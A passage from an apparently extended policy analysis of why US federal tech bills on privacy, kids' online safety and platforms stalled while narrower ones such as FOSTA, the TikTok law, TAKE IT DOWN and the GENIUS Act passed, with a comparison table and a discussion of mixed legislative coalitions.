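Brookings said the decision was Pelosi's and thought the House would probably have passed the bill if she had brought it up. That seems right, since after a 53 to 2 committee vote she could have brought it up quickly under suspension of the rules. In *Federal privacy law highly unlikely in 2026* (Quinlan, 2026), privacy lawyer David Saunders says that Congress ranks the economy, immigration and national security above privacy. This may explain why nobody pushes for a vote, but a shortage of floor time doesn't explain why the House didn't vote on the bill in 2022.

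The Senate was the harder obstacle. Cantwell said ADPPA had "major enforcement holes" and criticised it for lacking a duty of loyalty, which would have banned companies from using people's data in ways likely to injure them. Her own bill would have let people sue without first giving the company a chance to fix the problem. As committee chair, she could decide whether to hold a markup of ADPPA, and she never held one.

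Brookings considered the remaining differences small and expected a strong House vote to put pressure on the Senate. But the differences seem to have mattered to Cantwell, because the terms she obtained two years later included an immediate right to sue. With Pelosi's support, the bill would probably have passed the House, but then either Cantwell would have had to change her mind or Republicans would have had to make further concessions on private suits, which they had already found hard to accept. The bill died when the 117th Congress ended in January 2023.

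Forty-eight public interest groups wrote to Pelosi in August 2022, calling the bill a "meaningful compromise" and warning that failure might set the issue back for years. No comprehensive privacy bill has had a full committee vote since.

### The three drafts of 2024

On April 7, 2024, Cantwell and McMorris Rodgers, who by then chaired House Energy and Commerce, released a draft of the American Privacy Rights Act (APRA). Cantwell had not supported the 2022 bill. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The American Privacy Rights Act* (2024), the new draft, unlike the 2022 bill, let individuals sue as soon as the law took effect and barred companies from using arbitration clauses to keep serious privacy claims out of court. In return, it exempted small businesses entirely and no longer expressly preserved the Illinois biometric law, although people could still obtain some of the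 remedies available under that law.

The critics took much the same positions as before. The California agency again asked for a floor. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce complained that the draft preempted too little. It also opposed private suits, the provisions on algorithms and the right to opt out of targeted advertising. Support was still broad, and at a hearing on April 17 every witness agreed that the bill was the "best chance" of getting something done.

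McMorris Rodgers's committee released a second draft in May. Consumer advocates got a ban on targeted advertising to people under 17 and a way to make every registered data broker delete a person's data with a single request. Companies got longer deadlines for answering customers' requests and an exception to the algorithm opt-out where honoring it would be too costly or technically impracticable. The draft did not change the preemption provisions. The subcommittee approved it on May 23, though some members complained that its section on children was weaker than separate bills on the same subject.

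A third draft appeared on June 20, a week before the full committee was due to vote. McMorris Rodgers had removed the ban on discriminatory uses of data, the required assessments of algorithms, and the right to opt out of automated decisions on matters such as housing and credit. Removing these binding duties diluted the bill and was meant to win over Republicans.

The new text lost the bill supporters on the left almost at once. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, which had been among ADPPA's strongest advocates, came out against it, and other civil rights and privacy groups asked the House committee to postpone the vote. The changes also won too little support on the right. House Republican leaders, including Majority Leader Steve Scalise, still opposed the bill, mainly because it kept the private right of action. On June 27 McMorris Rodgers cancelled the markup minutes before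 it was to begin.

The deletions met a real Republican objection, but two bigger ones were still holding up the bill: private lawsuits and the exceptions to preemption. Weakening a provision wins over its opponents only if they have no bigger objection left. Meeting the objection to private lawsuits would probably have lost Cantwell, who had refused to back a bill that delayed the right to sue. Widening preemption would have increased California's opposition.

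The bill would probably have failed even if McMorris Rodgers had kept the civil rights provisions in the third draft. Democrats and some Republicans might well have approved it in committee, as they had approved ADPPA, but her party's leaders controlled the floor and did not want to bring it to a vote. The lasting effect of removing the provisions was that civil rights groups learned that protections they had bargained for in 2022 could disappear a week before a vote.

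### A Republican bill in 2026

Republicans won the White House and the Senate in November 2024 and kept the House. McMorris Rodgers retired, and her successor as chair, Brett Guthrie of Kentucky, set up a privacy working group in February 2025 with no Democratic members. John Joyce of Pennsylvania, who led the group, introduced its bill, the SECURE Data Act, in April 2026. LegiScan's *US HB8413* (2026) lists 11 sponsors, all Republicans.

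The bill would give people the right to see what companies do with their data, to correct or delete it, and to opt out of its sale and of targeted advertising. Companies would need consent to process sensitive data, and could collect only what is necessary for purposes they themselves have disclosed. Only the Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general could sue, and they would first have to give the company 45 days to fix the violation, according to Roll Call's *GOP data privacy bill tries again to set national standard* (2026).

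The SECURE Data Act's preemption clause is also much wider than those in ADPPA and APRA. It would override any state law that "relates to" its provisions (Zweifel-Keegan and Botero, *SECURE Data Act*, 2026). The earlier bills used the phrase "covered by", which the Supreme Court has read as displacing state law only where the federal law largely takes over the subject, according to Brookings. At a hearing on June 3, Pallone said the bill would end Maryland's ban on selling sensitive data and Californians' right to have all data brokers delete their data in one step. He said it would also override state laws on robocalls, wiretapping and children's online safety (Roll Call, *Consent questions raised at data privacy bill hearing*, 2026).

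Guthrie defended the one-party approach by saying that McMorris Rodgers had faced a Democratic Senate and president and needed a bill they would accept. But with 53 Republican senators, a privacy bill still needed at least seven Democratic votes to overcome a filibuster, and the SECURE Data Act offers Democrats neither a federal minimum that states could exceed nor a right for individuals to sue. Some House Republicans were also uneasy with the bill. At the hearing, Kat Cammack of Florida wanted companies to obtain explicit consent before sharing data, and Cliff Bentz of Oregon asked what consent is worth when people click "yes" without reading.

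The bill is still pending and has had no committee vote. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Chairman Guthrie Announces Full Committee Markup of 29 Bills* (2026) does not include it among the bills for the July 20 markup. As of late August, LegiScan had recorded no action since the referral. In September, Cobun Zweifel-Keegan of the privacy professionals' association IAPP told Quinlan that the chance of a comprehensive law in 2026 was "vanishingly small".

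### From five state laws to 24

When the House committee approved ADPPA, five states had comprehensive privacy laws: California, Colorado, Connecticut, Utah and Virginia. MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, counted 13 in February 2024, shortly before the first APRA draft. The total reached 20 by the end of that year and stayed there through 2025. Alabama, Louisiana, Oklahoma and Vermont passed laws in 2026, bringing the total to 24 (Marwick, 2026, *A New Agenda for Tech Regulation Beyond AI*). Counts of 23 leave out Florida, whose law applies only to very large companies.

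Committee support for a federal law has weakened as state laws have multiplied, even though each new state law gives companies another reason to want a single rule. Jones (2026), in *CCIA Report Highlights Expanding State Privacy Regulation*, reports the trade group's warning about a "growing patchwork" and its call for a national framework. ADPPA got 53 votes in committee when there were five state laws. In 2026, with more than 20, the committee's leaders had a one-party bill and no markup. Three attempts are too few to prove much, especially as control of Congress changed between them, but the content of the state laws offers a plausible explanation.

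Most states with comprehensive privacy laws copied Virginia's, which gives consumers a list of rights and leaves enforcement to the attorney general. None of these state laws gives individuals a general right to sue over privacy violations. A company that already complies with several of them has some extra costs for each new one, but little exposure to private lawsuits. For that company, accepting such lawsuits nationwide in return for a single federal rule is a worse deal than it might have seemed in 2022. It would do better if Congress copied the state model and barred states from adding to it.

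The SECURE Data Act comes close to that. Its drafters borrowed largely from Kentucky's law, according to LaCasse's *US SECURE Data Act faces criticism during first hearing in Congress*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which had criticised APRA, endorsed the new bill in its *US Chamber Statement for Record on the SECURE Data Act*, saying the bill built on an approach that more than 2,500 state lawmakers of both parties had supported. This doesn't prove that the Chamber had raised its demands, because the two bills differ on the points it cares about most. But it could now cite 20-odd state laws as evidence that its preferred terms were the moderate ones.

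Kate Goodloe of the Business Software Alliance, another trade group, told the June hearing that 21 of the 22 state laws she counted share the same core structure. She worried that states had already made some 30 amendments and that the shared structure might not last. On this account, companies want a ceiling more to prevent future differences between state laws than to remove current ones. States object to a ceiling because it would limit their future laws. Hawaii has no comprehensive privacy law, yet its consumer protection office opposed the SECURE Data Act because a ceiling would stop the legislature from passing stronger laws later, according to Maui Now's *Hawaiʻi OCP opposes federal act* (2026).

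Each new law also creates officials who enforce it and residents who would notice if it went away. In 2022 California led the opposition, backed by a group of other states' attorneys general. In June 2026 its privacy agency joined 18 attorneys general in opposing the Republican bill. How much this influences members of Congress depends on their party and on how strict their state's law is. A Virginia Republican gives up little by voting for a federal bill that resembles Virginia's law, while members from Maryland and Vermont, which have stricter laws, would give up more.

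Judging by the sponsor list, party seems to matter more than home state. Six of the SECURE Data Act's 11 sponsors come from states with their own comprehensive privacy laws. One of them, California Republican Jay Obernolte, is willing to override the law that Pelosi protected. Democrats now have both party and state reasons to defend state laws. Pallone accepted a federal ceiling on state laws in 2022, when his state, New Jersey, had no comprehensive law. New Jersey passed one in 2024, and in 2026 he was defending state laws against a much broader ceiling, with no private right to sue to offset it.

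Pallone said at the June hearing that he still hoped for a compromise along the lines of the two earlier bills. Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, so they will choose the starting text, but a bill will need Republican votes in the Senate and President Trump's signature. An updated ADPPA would override 24 state laws instead of five. Its sponsors would also be asking Republicans to accept private suits, which almost none of those states allow.

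## What separates the tech bills that became law from those that stalled?

The bills on platforms, app stores and personal data all died before either chamber voted on them. The Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA) got much further, which makes its failure harder to explain. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Marsha Blackburn, who also sponsored the app store bill, first introduced it in 2022. On July 30, 2024, the Senate passed it 91 to 3 in a package with new privacy rules for children and teenagers, and President Biden urged the House to pass the package too. The House never voted on it, and it died when the 118th Congress ended.

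### A duty of care and its critics

KOSA's main provision is a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent specified harms, including eating disorders, depression and anxiety. The duty covers design features such as endless scroll and algorithmic recommendations. The bill would apply to platforms that minors use, including social media, online games, messaging apps and video streamers (Senate Commerce Committee, *Commerce Committee Advances Kids Online Safety Legislation*).

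Suppose a company's own research showed that its recommendations led 14-year-olds from dieting videos to videos promoting starvation. The company would have to take reasonable steps to address this, such as changing how it ranks those videos for teenagers. If it did nothing, the Federal Trade Commission could sue.

Under the 2024 text, individuals could not sue, and state attorneys general could enforce other parts of the bill but not the duty of care. The sponsors had removed the states' power to enforce that duty in February 2024 because gay and transgender rights groups feared Republican attorneys general would use it against material about gay and transgender people. Several of those groups then dropped their opposition.

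Other free-speech critics did not. Kate Ruane of the Center for Democracy and Technology told The Record that KOSA would let the government "create incentives for censorship" (*Kids’ online safety bill faces dim prospects of passage this session*). Opponents expect companies facing large fines to remove lawful material, including information about being gay or eating healthily, because they cannot be sure a regulator will consider it harmless.

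House Republican leaders had a similar worry about different speech. Speaker Mike Johnson said in December 2024 that Congress had to be sure the bill would not "open the door for violations of free speech". Majority Leader Steve Scalise warned that it would "empower dangerous people", according to *Congress takes aim at online harms and misses the center mass*, a Blaze opinion piece that disagreed with him. Many conservatives feared that officials in a Democratic administration would treat their views on abortion or gender as harmful to teenagers. Both camps were therefore objecting to officials' discretion to decide what is reasonable. John Perrino of the Internet Society, who has taken no position on the bill, told The Record that this judgement can change with each administration.

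The sponsors replied that the duty concerned design, not content, and that minors could still search for whatever they liked. This answers only part of the objection. To show that a feed caused an eating disorder, a regulator would have to look at its content, since an endless feed of cooking videos does not cause one. Other features, such as late-night notifications or messages from strangers, can be judged without looking at anyone's opinions. A bill confined to those would have been easier to defend, but it would have left out much of what the parents campaigning for KOSA blame for their children's deaths.

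In September 2024 the House Energy and Commerce Committee approved a weaker version, which also stalled. That December, Blackburn and Blumenthal added speech protections they had negotiated with the social media company X. Its owner, Elon Musk, endorsed the bill, but Johnson still would not schedule a vote.

### The House passes its own version

In the next Congress, House Republican leaders worked on an alternative. A subcommittee held a hearing on 19 draft child safety bills in December 2025, according to Children and Screens' *Policy Update January 2026* (2026). The full committee combined 12 bills into the Kids Internet and Digital Safety (KIDS) Act and approved it along party lines on March 5, 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kids Online Safety Bills Hit Hurdles in Congress* (2026). The KIDS Act contained a version of KOSA without the duty of care.

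On June 22 committee chair Brett Guthrie announced a revised text he had negotiated with Frank Pallone, the committee's senior Democrat. Blumenthal called it "dead in the Senate" the same day, according to MediaPost's *House Lawmakers Unveil Revised Kids Safety Bill* (2026). The House passed it a week later under suspension of the rules by 267 votes to 117, which was 11 votes more than the required two-thirds.

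The bill the House passed would require platforms to have "reasonable policies" to address harms such as threats of violence, sexual exploitation and the sale of drugs and alcohol, according to Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026). Most of these are already crimes, so regulators would have less room to decide what counts as harmful than under the Senate's list. However, the House version of KOSA does not cover depression or eating disorders. The bill would also require parental controls on games, private messages and AI chatbots.

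Pallone won concessions in return for his support. The Republican bill had overridden state laws on the same subjects, but the revised KIDS Act lets states go further, including by imposing their own duty of care. Republicans also stopped insisting that platforms be responsible only for users they actually know are minors. Josh Golin of Fairplay, a children's advocacy group, told The Record that the agreement on preemption of state laws gave him hope for one on the duty of care. The agreement also shows that the parties can negotiate over preemption, which did so much damage to the privacy bills, when parents are lobbying against it.

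The KIDS Act lost supporters by leaving out the duty of care, and it still didn't win over the free-speech groups. Carolyn Iodice of the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression said the bill would still give officials unprecedented power over the internet. Joe Mullin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argued that platforms would check everyone's age to avoid liability. Law professor Mary Graw Leary, by contrast, said the bill would help companies defend themselves in court by suggesting that they have no duty to design safe products.

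Leary's objection became more important in August, when *August 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that Meta had settled with 52 attorneys general for up to $17.1 billion. Meta admitted no wrongdoing, but agreed to restrict teenagers' night-time access, limit their daily use, verify ages and accept an independent auditor. Lawsuits under existing law had won binding rules for one company while Congress was still arguing about a general law. Advocates have less reason to accept a weak federal law if they expect more settlements like this. Meta now has some reason to want its rivals bound by the same rules.

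The Senate Commerce Committee unanimously approved KOSA, including its duty of care, on August 5 (Hagen 2026, *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*). The bill had 75 cosponsors, more than enough for cloture. At the markup, Blackburn called the House version "toothless" and said the Senate would not accept it.

Shortly before the October recess, Blumenthal asked the Senate to pass KOSA by unanimous consent, but Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected, according to Roll Call's *Houchin looks to push kids social media ban in lame duck* (2026). Members of both chambers described the duty of care as a red line. Majority Leader John Thune could still bring the bill up under the slower procedure, but that would take scarce floor time for a bill that House leaders reject.

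Axios' *The kids' online safety push gets more complicated* (2026) reported that the White House offered to back KOSA if Congress overrode some state AI laws, and that child safety groups were uncomfortable with the trade. Both KOSA and the KIDS Act are still pending, and the House and Senate have not agreed on one text.

### Four bills that became law

Congress passed several prominent technology laws during or shortly before the same period. The Allow States and Victims to Fight Online Sex Trafficking Act (FOSTA) of 2018 is the most similar to KOSA, because it also exposed websites to lawsuits. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects websites from most liability for what their users post. FOSTA removed that protection for sites that knowingly assist sex trafficking, so victims could sue and states could prosecute. Its main target was Backpage, a classified advertising site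 that carried ads for sex, some involving children.

The House passed FOSTA 388 to 25 in February 2018, the Senate passed it 97 to 2 in March, and Trump signed it on April 11. The Internet Association, a trade group that then represented Google, Facebook and Amazon, had opposed the Senate's bill but endorsed it in November 2017 after the sponsors narrowed the definition of knowing assistance.

FOSTA's results were disappointing. Federal agents seized Backpage five days before Trump signed the law, using powers they already had. In 2021 the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, reported that prosecutors had used FOSTA's new criminal offence only once and that no victim had won damages under the law. Craigslist closed its personal ads section, and sex workers said they had lost the sites they used to screen out dangerous clients. This is fairly good evidence for the claim by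 KOSA's critics that cautious companies will remove more than the law requires.

The TikTok law moved much faster. Mike Gallagher, a Wisconsin Republican, and Raja Krishnamoorthi, an Illinois Democrat, introduced it on March 5, 2024. It required ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, to sell the app or lose access to American app stores. Two days later TikTok prompted its users to phone Congress, and the calls overwhelmed members' offices. The House committee approved the bill 50 to 0 that afternoon, and the House passed it 352 to 65 the following week.

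The Senate moved more slowly, so House leaders added a revised TikTok bill, which allowed more time for a sale, to an aid package for Ukraine, Israel and Taiwan. The Senate passed the package 79 to 18, and Biden signed it on April 24, 50 days after the bill's introduction. Senators who disliked the TikTok provision would have had to vote against the aid to stop it.

The Supreme Court upheld the TikTok law in January 2025, but Trump told the Justice Department not to enforce it and kept extending the deadline for ByteDance to sell. TikTok stayed in the app stores for most of the next year. In January 2026 a new joint venture took control of the app's US data and algorithm, with ByteDance keeping a stake of just under 20 percent. In practice, the law's effect depended on whether the president chose to enforce it.

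The TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated fakes. Platforms must remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request, and the Federal Trade Commission can penalise those that don't. Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, who had both voted for AICOA in committee, sponsored the bill. The Senate passed it by unanimous consent in December 2024, too late for the House to act, and again in February 2025. The House passed it 409 to 2 in April. Meta, Google and Microsoft supported it, Melania Trump campaigned for it, and President Trump signed it in May.

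The Electronic Frontier Foundation and the Center for Democracy and Technology opposed the removal rule because the law does not penalize false requests, so people could use it to take down lawful material. The president had joked to Congress that he would use the law. Even the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which had campaigned for years to make this abuse a crime, warned that officials might enforce the removal rule selectively. Congress addressed hardly any of these concerns in the final text. The platforms might have pressed harder for changes if the rule had threatened their business.

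The GENIUS Act, also from 2025, regulates stablecoins, digital tokens that their issuers promise to redeem at a fixed value, usually one dollar. Issuers must hold safe assets worth at least as much as the tokens in circulation. They had wanted such a law because banks and large companies were wary of using stablecoins without one. There was also a dispute over state law, which Congress settled by dividing issuers by size. Those with up to $10 billion in tokens may choose a state regulator if the state's rules are similar to the federal ones.

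Republicans first tried to bring the GENIUS Act to the Senate floor on May 8, but Democrats who had backed it in committee helped defeat the cloture motion, 48 to 49. After more negotiation, a second attempt succeeded eleven days later with 66 votes. The Senate passed the bill 68 to 30 in June, the House passed it 308 to 122 in July, and Trump signed it the next day. The failed cloture vote helped the sponsors find out what concessions they needed to make to win the remaining votes. Schumer never held such a vote on AICOA.

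Democratic opponents led by Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts said the law did too little to protect customers and allowed Trump's family to profit from its own stablecoin. Banks complained about a loophole. The law bars stablecoin issuers from paying interest, which could draw deposits out of banks, but exchanges that sell the tokens can pay rewards that look much like interest.

### Eleven bills compared

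In 2023, the Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously approved the STOP CSAM Act, which would let victims of child sexual abuse sue platforms that host images of the abuse. In July 2024, the Senate passed the DEFIANCE Act by unanimous consent. That bill would let people sue over sexual deepfakes of themselves. Neither bill reached a House vote before that Congress ended.

In the table, a narrow bill deals with one product, one company or one kind of conduct. The platform column gives the position of the largest US platforms as of the last stage the bill reached. The merger fee package contains the three antitrust measures of 2022.

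| Bill | Result | Who bears the main cost | Largest US platforms | Preemption dispute | Private suits | Breadth | Must-pass vehicle | President's backing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FOSTA (2018) | Law | Sites that host sex ads | Supportive, after opposing | No | Yes | Narrow | No | Yes |
| Merger fee package (2022) | Law | Companies making very large mergers | Mixed | No | No | Narrow | Spending | Yes |
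| TikTok law (2024) | Law | ByteDance | Neutral in public | No | No | Narrow | Foreign aid | Yes |
| TAKE IT DOWN Act (2025) | Law | People who post the images | Supportive | No | No | Narrow | No | Yes |
| GENIUS Act (2025) | Law | Stablecoin issuers, who wanted it | Mostly neutral | Yes, settled | No | Narrow | No | Yes |
| AICOA (2022) | Stalled | The largest platforms | Opposed | No | No | Broad | No | Yes |
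| Open App Markets Act (2022) | Stalled | Apple and Google | Apple and Google opposed | No | Yes | Narrow | No | Yes |
| ADPPA (2022) | Stalled | Most companies that hold personal data | Mixed | Yes | Yes | Broad | No | No |
| STOP CSAM Act (2023) | Stalled | Platforms | Mostly opposed | No | Yes | Narrow | No | No |
| KOSA (2024) | Stalled | Social media, games and messaging | Mostly opposed | Not until 2025 | No | Broad | No | Yes |
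| DEFIANCE Act (2024) | Stalled | People who make or share deepfakes | Neutral | No | Yes | Narrow | No | No |

The bills that became law differ most clearly from those that stalled in who pays and how the largest US platforms reacted. Four bills still faced opposition from most of those platforms, or from the ones that would bear the cost, and all four stalled. None of the five enacted bills faced such opposition. The TikTok bill suggests that opposition matters when it comes from large American companies, since ByteDance fought as hard as anyone and lost almost every vote.

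All five enacted bills were narrow and all three broad bills stalled, but three narrow bills also stalled, so a narrow scope was not enough. Four of the six stalled bills allowed private lawsuits, compared with one of the five enacted bills. The president supported every enacted bill, but also three that stalled. Biden's support for AICOA and KOSA did not persuade the leaders who controlled the floor.

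Only two of the laws passed as part of a must-pass bill, and both might have died otherwise. The must-pass column is less informative than it looks because inclusion in such a bill is a sign that party leaders already favour the measure. Preemption barely separates the bills that became law from those that stalled, because most of them did not raise it.

These patterns are not strong statistical evidence. If platform opposition had no effect and chance alone decided which five of the eleven bills became law, all five would still come from the seven bills without that opposition about one time in 22. The equivalent figure for presidential backing, or for narrowness, is one in eight. With seven features to choose from, the chance that at least one would look as striking as platform opposition is as high as about one in four, even if none mattered.

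The bills are also not a random sample, because they were chosen for being well known, and people remember bills that caused a fight. Few people outside retail have heard of the INFORM Consumers Act, which became law in the December 2022 spending package and requires online marketplaces to verify high-volume sellers. It fits the pattern, since Amazon opposed early versions and then supported a narrower one. The foreign aid package that contained the TikTok law also banned data brokers from selling sensitive data to China and other adversaries, but this narrow privacy measure got much less attention.

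The features also overlap. A narrow bill costs companies less, so they have less reason to oppose it, and a president risks less by endorsing it. A bill's good prospects can lead companies to support it, because a company that expects to lose may endorse the bill in return for better terms. FOSTA might be an example, since the Internet Association changed its position when the Senate bill already had many sponsors.

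Comparing bills on the same subject removes some of this overlap. TAKE IT DOWN and the DEFIANCE Act both deal with sexual deepfakes, both passed the Senate without a recorded vote, and neither faced a campaign by the largest platforms. The Senate passed the DEFIANCE Act again in January 2026, but the House had not taken it up as of November 17 (Mollenkamp 2026, *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation*). TAKE IT DOWN, which became law, relied on prosecutors and a federal agency and had the president's support, while the DEFIANCE Act relies on private suits and lacked his backing. This comparison suggests that a bill can stall without powerful corporate opponents, though it can't show whether the private suits or the lack of presidential backing made the difference.

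The STOP CSAM Act may soon provide a better test. In July, *Hawley Negotiates Inclusion of STOP CSAM Act in Senate NDAA* (2026), from Sen. Hawley's office, announced that the bill was in a package of amendments to the Senate's annual defence bill. Mollenkamp reported in November that it was still there. The act lets victims sue large American platforms over their conduct, which gives it two of the features associated with failure, but it is now attached to a must-pass bill. If House and Senate negotiators keep the right to sue in the final defence bill, that attachment will have mattered more than either feature. If they remove the right to sue and pass the rest, the platforms' position will look more important than the unanimous committee votes.

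## Can a coalition be too mixed to agree on a text?

The comparison of eleven bills records who opposed each one, but not whether its supporters wanted the same law. Often they didn't, as the splits over content moderation in AICOA and preemption in ADPPA showed. A coalition is mixed when its members agree that a problem needs a law but want different things from that law, and some coalitions may be too mixed to agree on any text.

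The argument has four steps:

1. A bill needs wide support to become law.
2. In tech policy, wide support comes from groups with different aims.
3. Groups with different aims need different texts.
4. Support for "doing something" therefore overstates support for any actual bill.

Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and majority parties rarely pass important laws alone. In every Congress from 1973 to 2016, the bills that became law had, on average, the support of more than 71 percent of minority-party members when the House first passed them by roll call. Between 1985 and 2016, majority parties set out 254 legislative priorities and got nothing on about half of them. They overcame opposition from most of the other party and all its top leaders to get most of what they wanted on only ten. Nine of those ten passed while one party held the House, the Senate and the White House, and no party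 will hold all three in 2027 and 2028.

These figures cover only bills that became law, so they show that a law usually needs votes from both parties, but not that a bill with support from both parties will usually pass.

The claim that different aims need different texts is the weakest part of the argument. A senator worried about Chinese surveillance and a senator worried about teenagers' screen time could both vote for the TikTok law. Different aims can prevent agreement only when supporters want opposite things from the same clause and some of them would rather have no law than lose on that clause.

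### A hundred senators

Suppose 40 senators want a strong bill that leaves state laws alone. Their second choice is the status quo, and their last is a bill that preempts state laws. Another 30 senators have the reverse ranking. The remaining 30 prefer the status quo to both bills.

If 70 senators want a law, but 40 would vote only for the strong bill and 30 only for the preemptive one, neither bill has a simple majority. Abolishing the 60-vote rule wouldn't help, and both bills would fail even without lobbying or a leader refusing to schedule a vote. A poll asking the senators whether Congress should act would still find 70 percent support.

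Suppose a sponsor drafts a compromise that overrides some state laws and preserves others. Some senators in each bloc accept it, and the rest would rather have no law.

| Text | Votes from the 40 who want a strong law | Votes from the 30 who want preemption | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong bill, no preemption | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Bill with preemption | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| Compromise that keeps half of each bloc | 20 | 15 | 35 |
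| Compromise that keeps four-fifths of each | 32 | 24 | 56 |
| Compromise that keeps nine-tenths of each | 36 | 27 | 63 |

The compromise reaches 60 votes only if it loses no more than ten of the 70 senators who want a law. If it keeps half of each bloc, it gets 35 votes, fewer than the strong bill got on its own. If it keeps four-fifths, it gets 56, enough for a simple majority, so the 60-vote rule decides the outcome. The losses don't have to be even. If all 40 senators who want a strong law stay, the sponsor needs 20 of the 30 who want preemption.

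Both bills fail because each bloc would rather have no law than the other bloc's law. If the 40 disliked preemption but still preferred a preemptive law to no law, the preemptive bill would get 70 votes even though the blocs still disagreed.

State legislatures can change that ranking, as the spread of state privacy laws suggests. Each new law gives senators who want strong rules less reason to accept preemption. It doesn't make senators who want a single national rule more willing to vote for a bill without preemption, because that bill would leave every state law in place.

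Something close to this happened on February 15, 2018, when the Senate rejected four immigration proposals in one day (Davies 2018, *Senate Blocks 4 Immigration Proposals, Deepening Stalemate on Dreamers*). Each needed 60 votes. Three would have given young immigrants without legal status a path to citizenship. Of these, a bipartisan plan that included $25 billion for border security got 54 votes, and a narrower one from John McCain and Chris Coons got 52 (Education Week 2018). Chuck Grassley's plan, which President Trump supported, got 39. The fourth proposal would have penalized cities that don't cooperate with immigration enforcement. Senator Lindsey Graham voted for all four and blamed "demagogues on the left and the right" (The Gazette).

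Nearly all Democrats voted for the bipartisan plan and most Republicans voted for Grassley's, so well over 60 senators voted for at least one path to citizenship. The parallel isn't exact, because the White House had threatened to veto the bipartisan plan, which gave Republicans a reason to vote no regardless of its text. Some senators may also have voted for a plan because they knew it would fail.

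If a bill failed because its coalition was too mixed, different supporters of the law should have blocked different versions of it. The privacy bills fit this pattern, since California Democrats, Maria Cantwell and House Republican leaders resisted them for three different reasons. But the Open App Markets Act and the DEFIANCE Act stalled even though neither bill's supporters were publicly divided over the text.

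### Evidence that varied support helps

Several political scientists have found that varied support makes a bill more likely to succeed, which seems to count against the argument. *Prioritized Interests* (Lorenz 2017), a dissertation whose main findings later appeared in the *Journal of Politics*, covers 4,757 bills introduced between 2005 and 2014. It uses data from MapLight, a nonprofit that records which organizations publicly support or oppose a bill. Lorenz sorted the organizations into 430 industries and causes and counted how many of these were on each side. Three drug companies count as one interest, while a doctors' association, a health insurer and a patients' group count as three.

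Committees were more likely to mark up or report a bill if its supporters came from a wider range of industries and causes than its opponents. A large increase in this advantage, about 18 more industries or causes, was associated with a 9.3 percent increase in the probability of committee action. A comparable increase in the number of supporting organizations was associated with a 10.8 percent decrease. Campaign contributions from the interests involved made no reliable difference.

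MapLight chose newsworthy bills, and committees reported 21 percent of them, compared with 7 percent of all bills. Lorenz argues that this selection probably makes the estimates too low. A more serious problem is that varied groups may endorse a bill because it already looks likely to advance. Lorenz controlled for the total number of groups lobbying on each bill, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

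Lorenz explained in LegBranch's *How divided government affects lobbyist influence in Congress* that committee time is scarce, so chairs prefer bills that can survive the later stages. Support from many industries and causes suggests that a bill can, because legislators from very different districts are each likely to find a supporter they care about. The pattern was stronger when no party controlled both chambers and the presidency, which will be the case again from January 2027.

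Legislators also benefit from support in the other party. In *The Bipartisan Path to Effective Lawmaking*, Harbridge-Yong, Volden and Wiseman (2022) used public bills introduced between 1973 and 2016 to calculate the average share of each member's cosponsors who came from the other party. They compared the same member's record in different Congresses, so the result doesn't simply reflect some members being better legislators than others. When a member's share was 19 percentage points higher, their effectiveness score was 6 to 8 percent higher, about the same gain as from two or three extra terms in office. The benefit did not shrink as the parties moved apart. It peaked when about half of a member's cosponsors came from each party.

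The score measures how far a member's bills advance, and some members have little interest in advancing bills. Harbridge-Yong told Vanderbilt University (2023) that for conservatives who want to limit the size of government, "inaction can be beneficial". These conservatives resemble the 30 senators in the example who prefer the status quo to both bills.

Neither study tests whether a coalition can be too mixed. The organizations in Lorenz's data endorsed a specific bill, and cosponsors sign one, so these supporters had already accepted a text, which is the step where a mixed coalition would fail. A group that wants a privacy law but rejects every draft appears in the data as an opponent or not at all.

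A mixed coalition can help a bill early on and hurt it later. A committee chair deciding whether to hold a hearing wants to know how many kinds of people care about the problem. At that stage, groups can testify together in favor of action while each still expects to improve the text. By the floor vote, the sponsors have chosen the wording on preemption, penalties and lawsuits, and each group can see what it has lost. Suppose a bill needs the support of five groups, and each has a 90 percent chance of accepting the final draft, independently of the others. The chance that all five accept it is about 59 percent. With ten such groups, it falls to about 35 percent.

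Junk (2019), in *When Diversity Works*, studied 122 lobbying coalitions working on 50 issues in five European countries. On issues that attracted a lot of lobbying, coalitions with more varied members were significantly more likely to get the policy they wanted, but on issues that attracted less, they were less successful than coalitions of similar groups. Junk's explanation is that dissimilar groups find it hard to work together, but strong competition gives them a reason to make the effort.

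This is some evidence against the idea that the privacy and competition bills, which attracted very heavy lobbying, failed because their coalitions were too mixed. But Junk's coalitions had agreed to lobby together, and European governments don't need 60 votes in a Senate, so the finding may not apply to Congress.

In an interview with Grossmann (2025), *Counterproductive interest group polarization*, the political scientist Jesse Crosson said that coalitions spanning the parties work as well as ever but have become rarer, and are harder to assemble and hold together through a long legislative process. Since about the 1990s, interest groups have increasingly taken positions outside their own field to show loyalty to a party. Crosson has heard of party leaders threatening to neglect a group's main issue if it keeps working with the other side, though this is anecdotal. If he is right, studies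 of the coalitions that do form make varied support look easier to get than it is.

### How opponents use the split

Opponents can defeat a bill that has majority support by adding something that only some of its supporters want. *In Search of Killer Amendments in the Modern Congress*, by Finocchiaro and Jenkins, explains the method with three legislators, who could here be voting on the imaginary Feed Choice Act. The sponsor wants the act without private lawsuits and would rather have no law than one that allows them. A consumer advocate wants private lawsuits but would accept the act without them. An opponent wants no law at all.

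Without amendments, the sponsor and the advocate would pass the act by two votes to one. The opponent therefore proposes an amendment letting users sue. The amendment passes because the advocate thinks it improves the act and the opponent expects it to lead to the act's defeat. The sponsor then joins the opponent in voting down the amended act.

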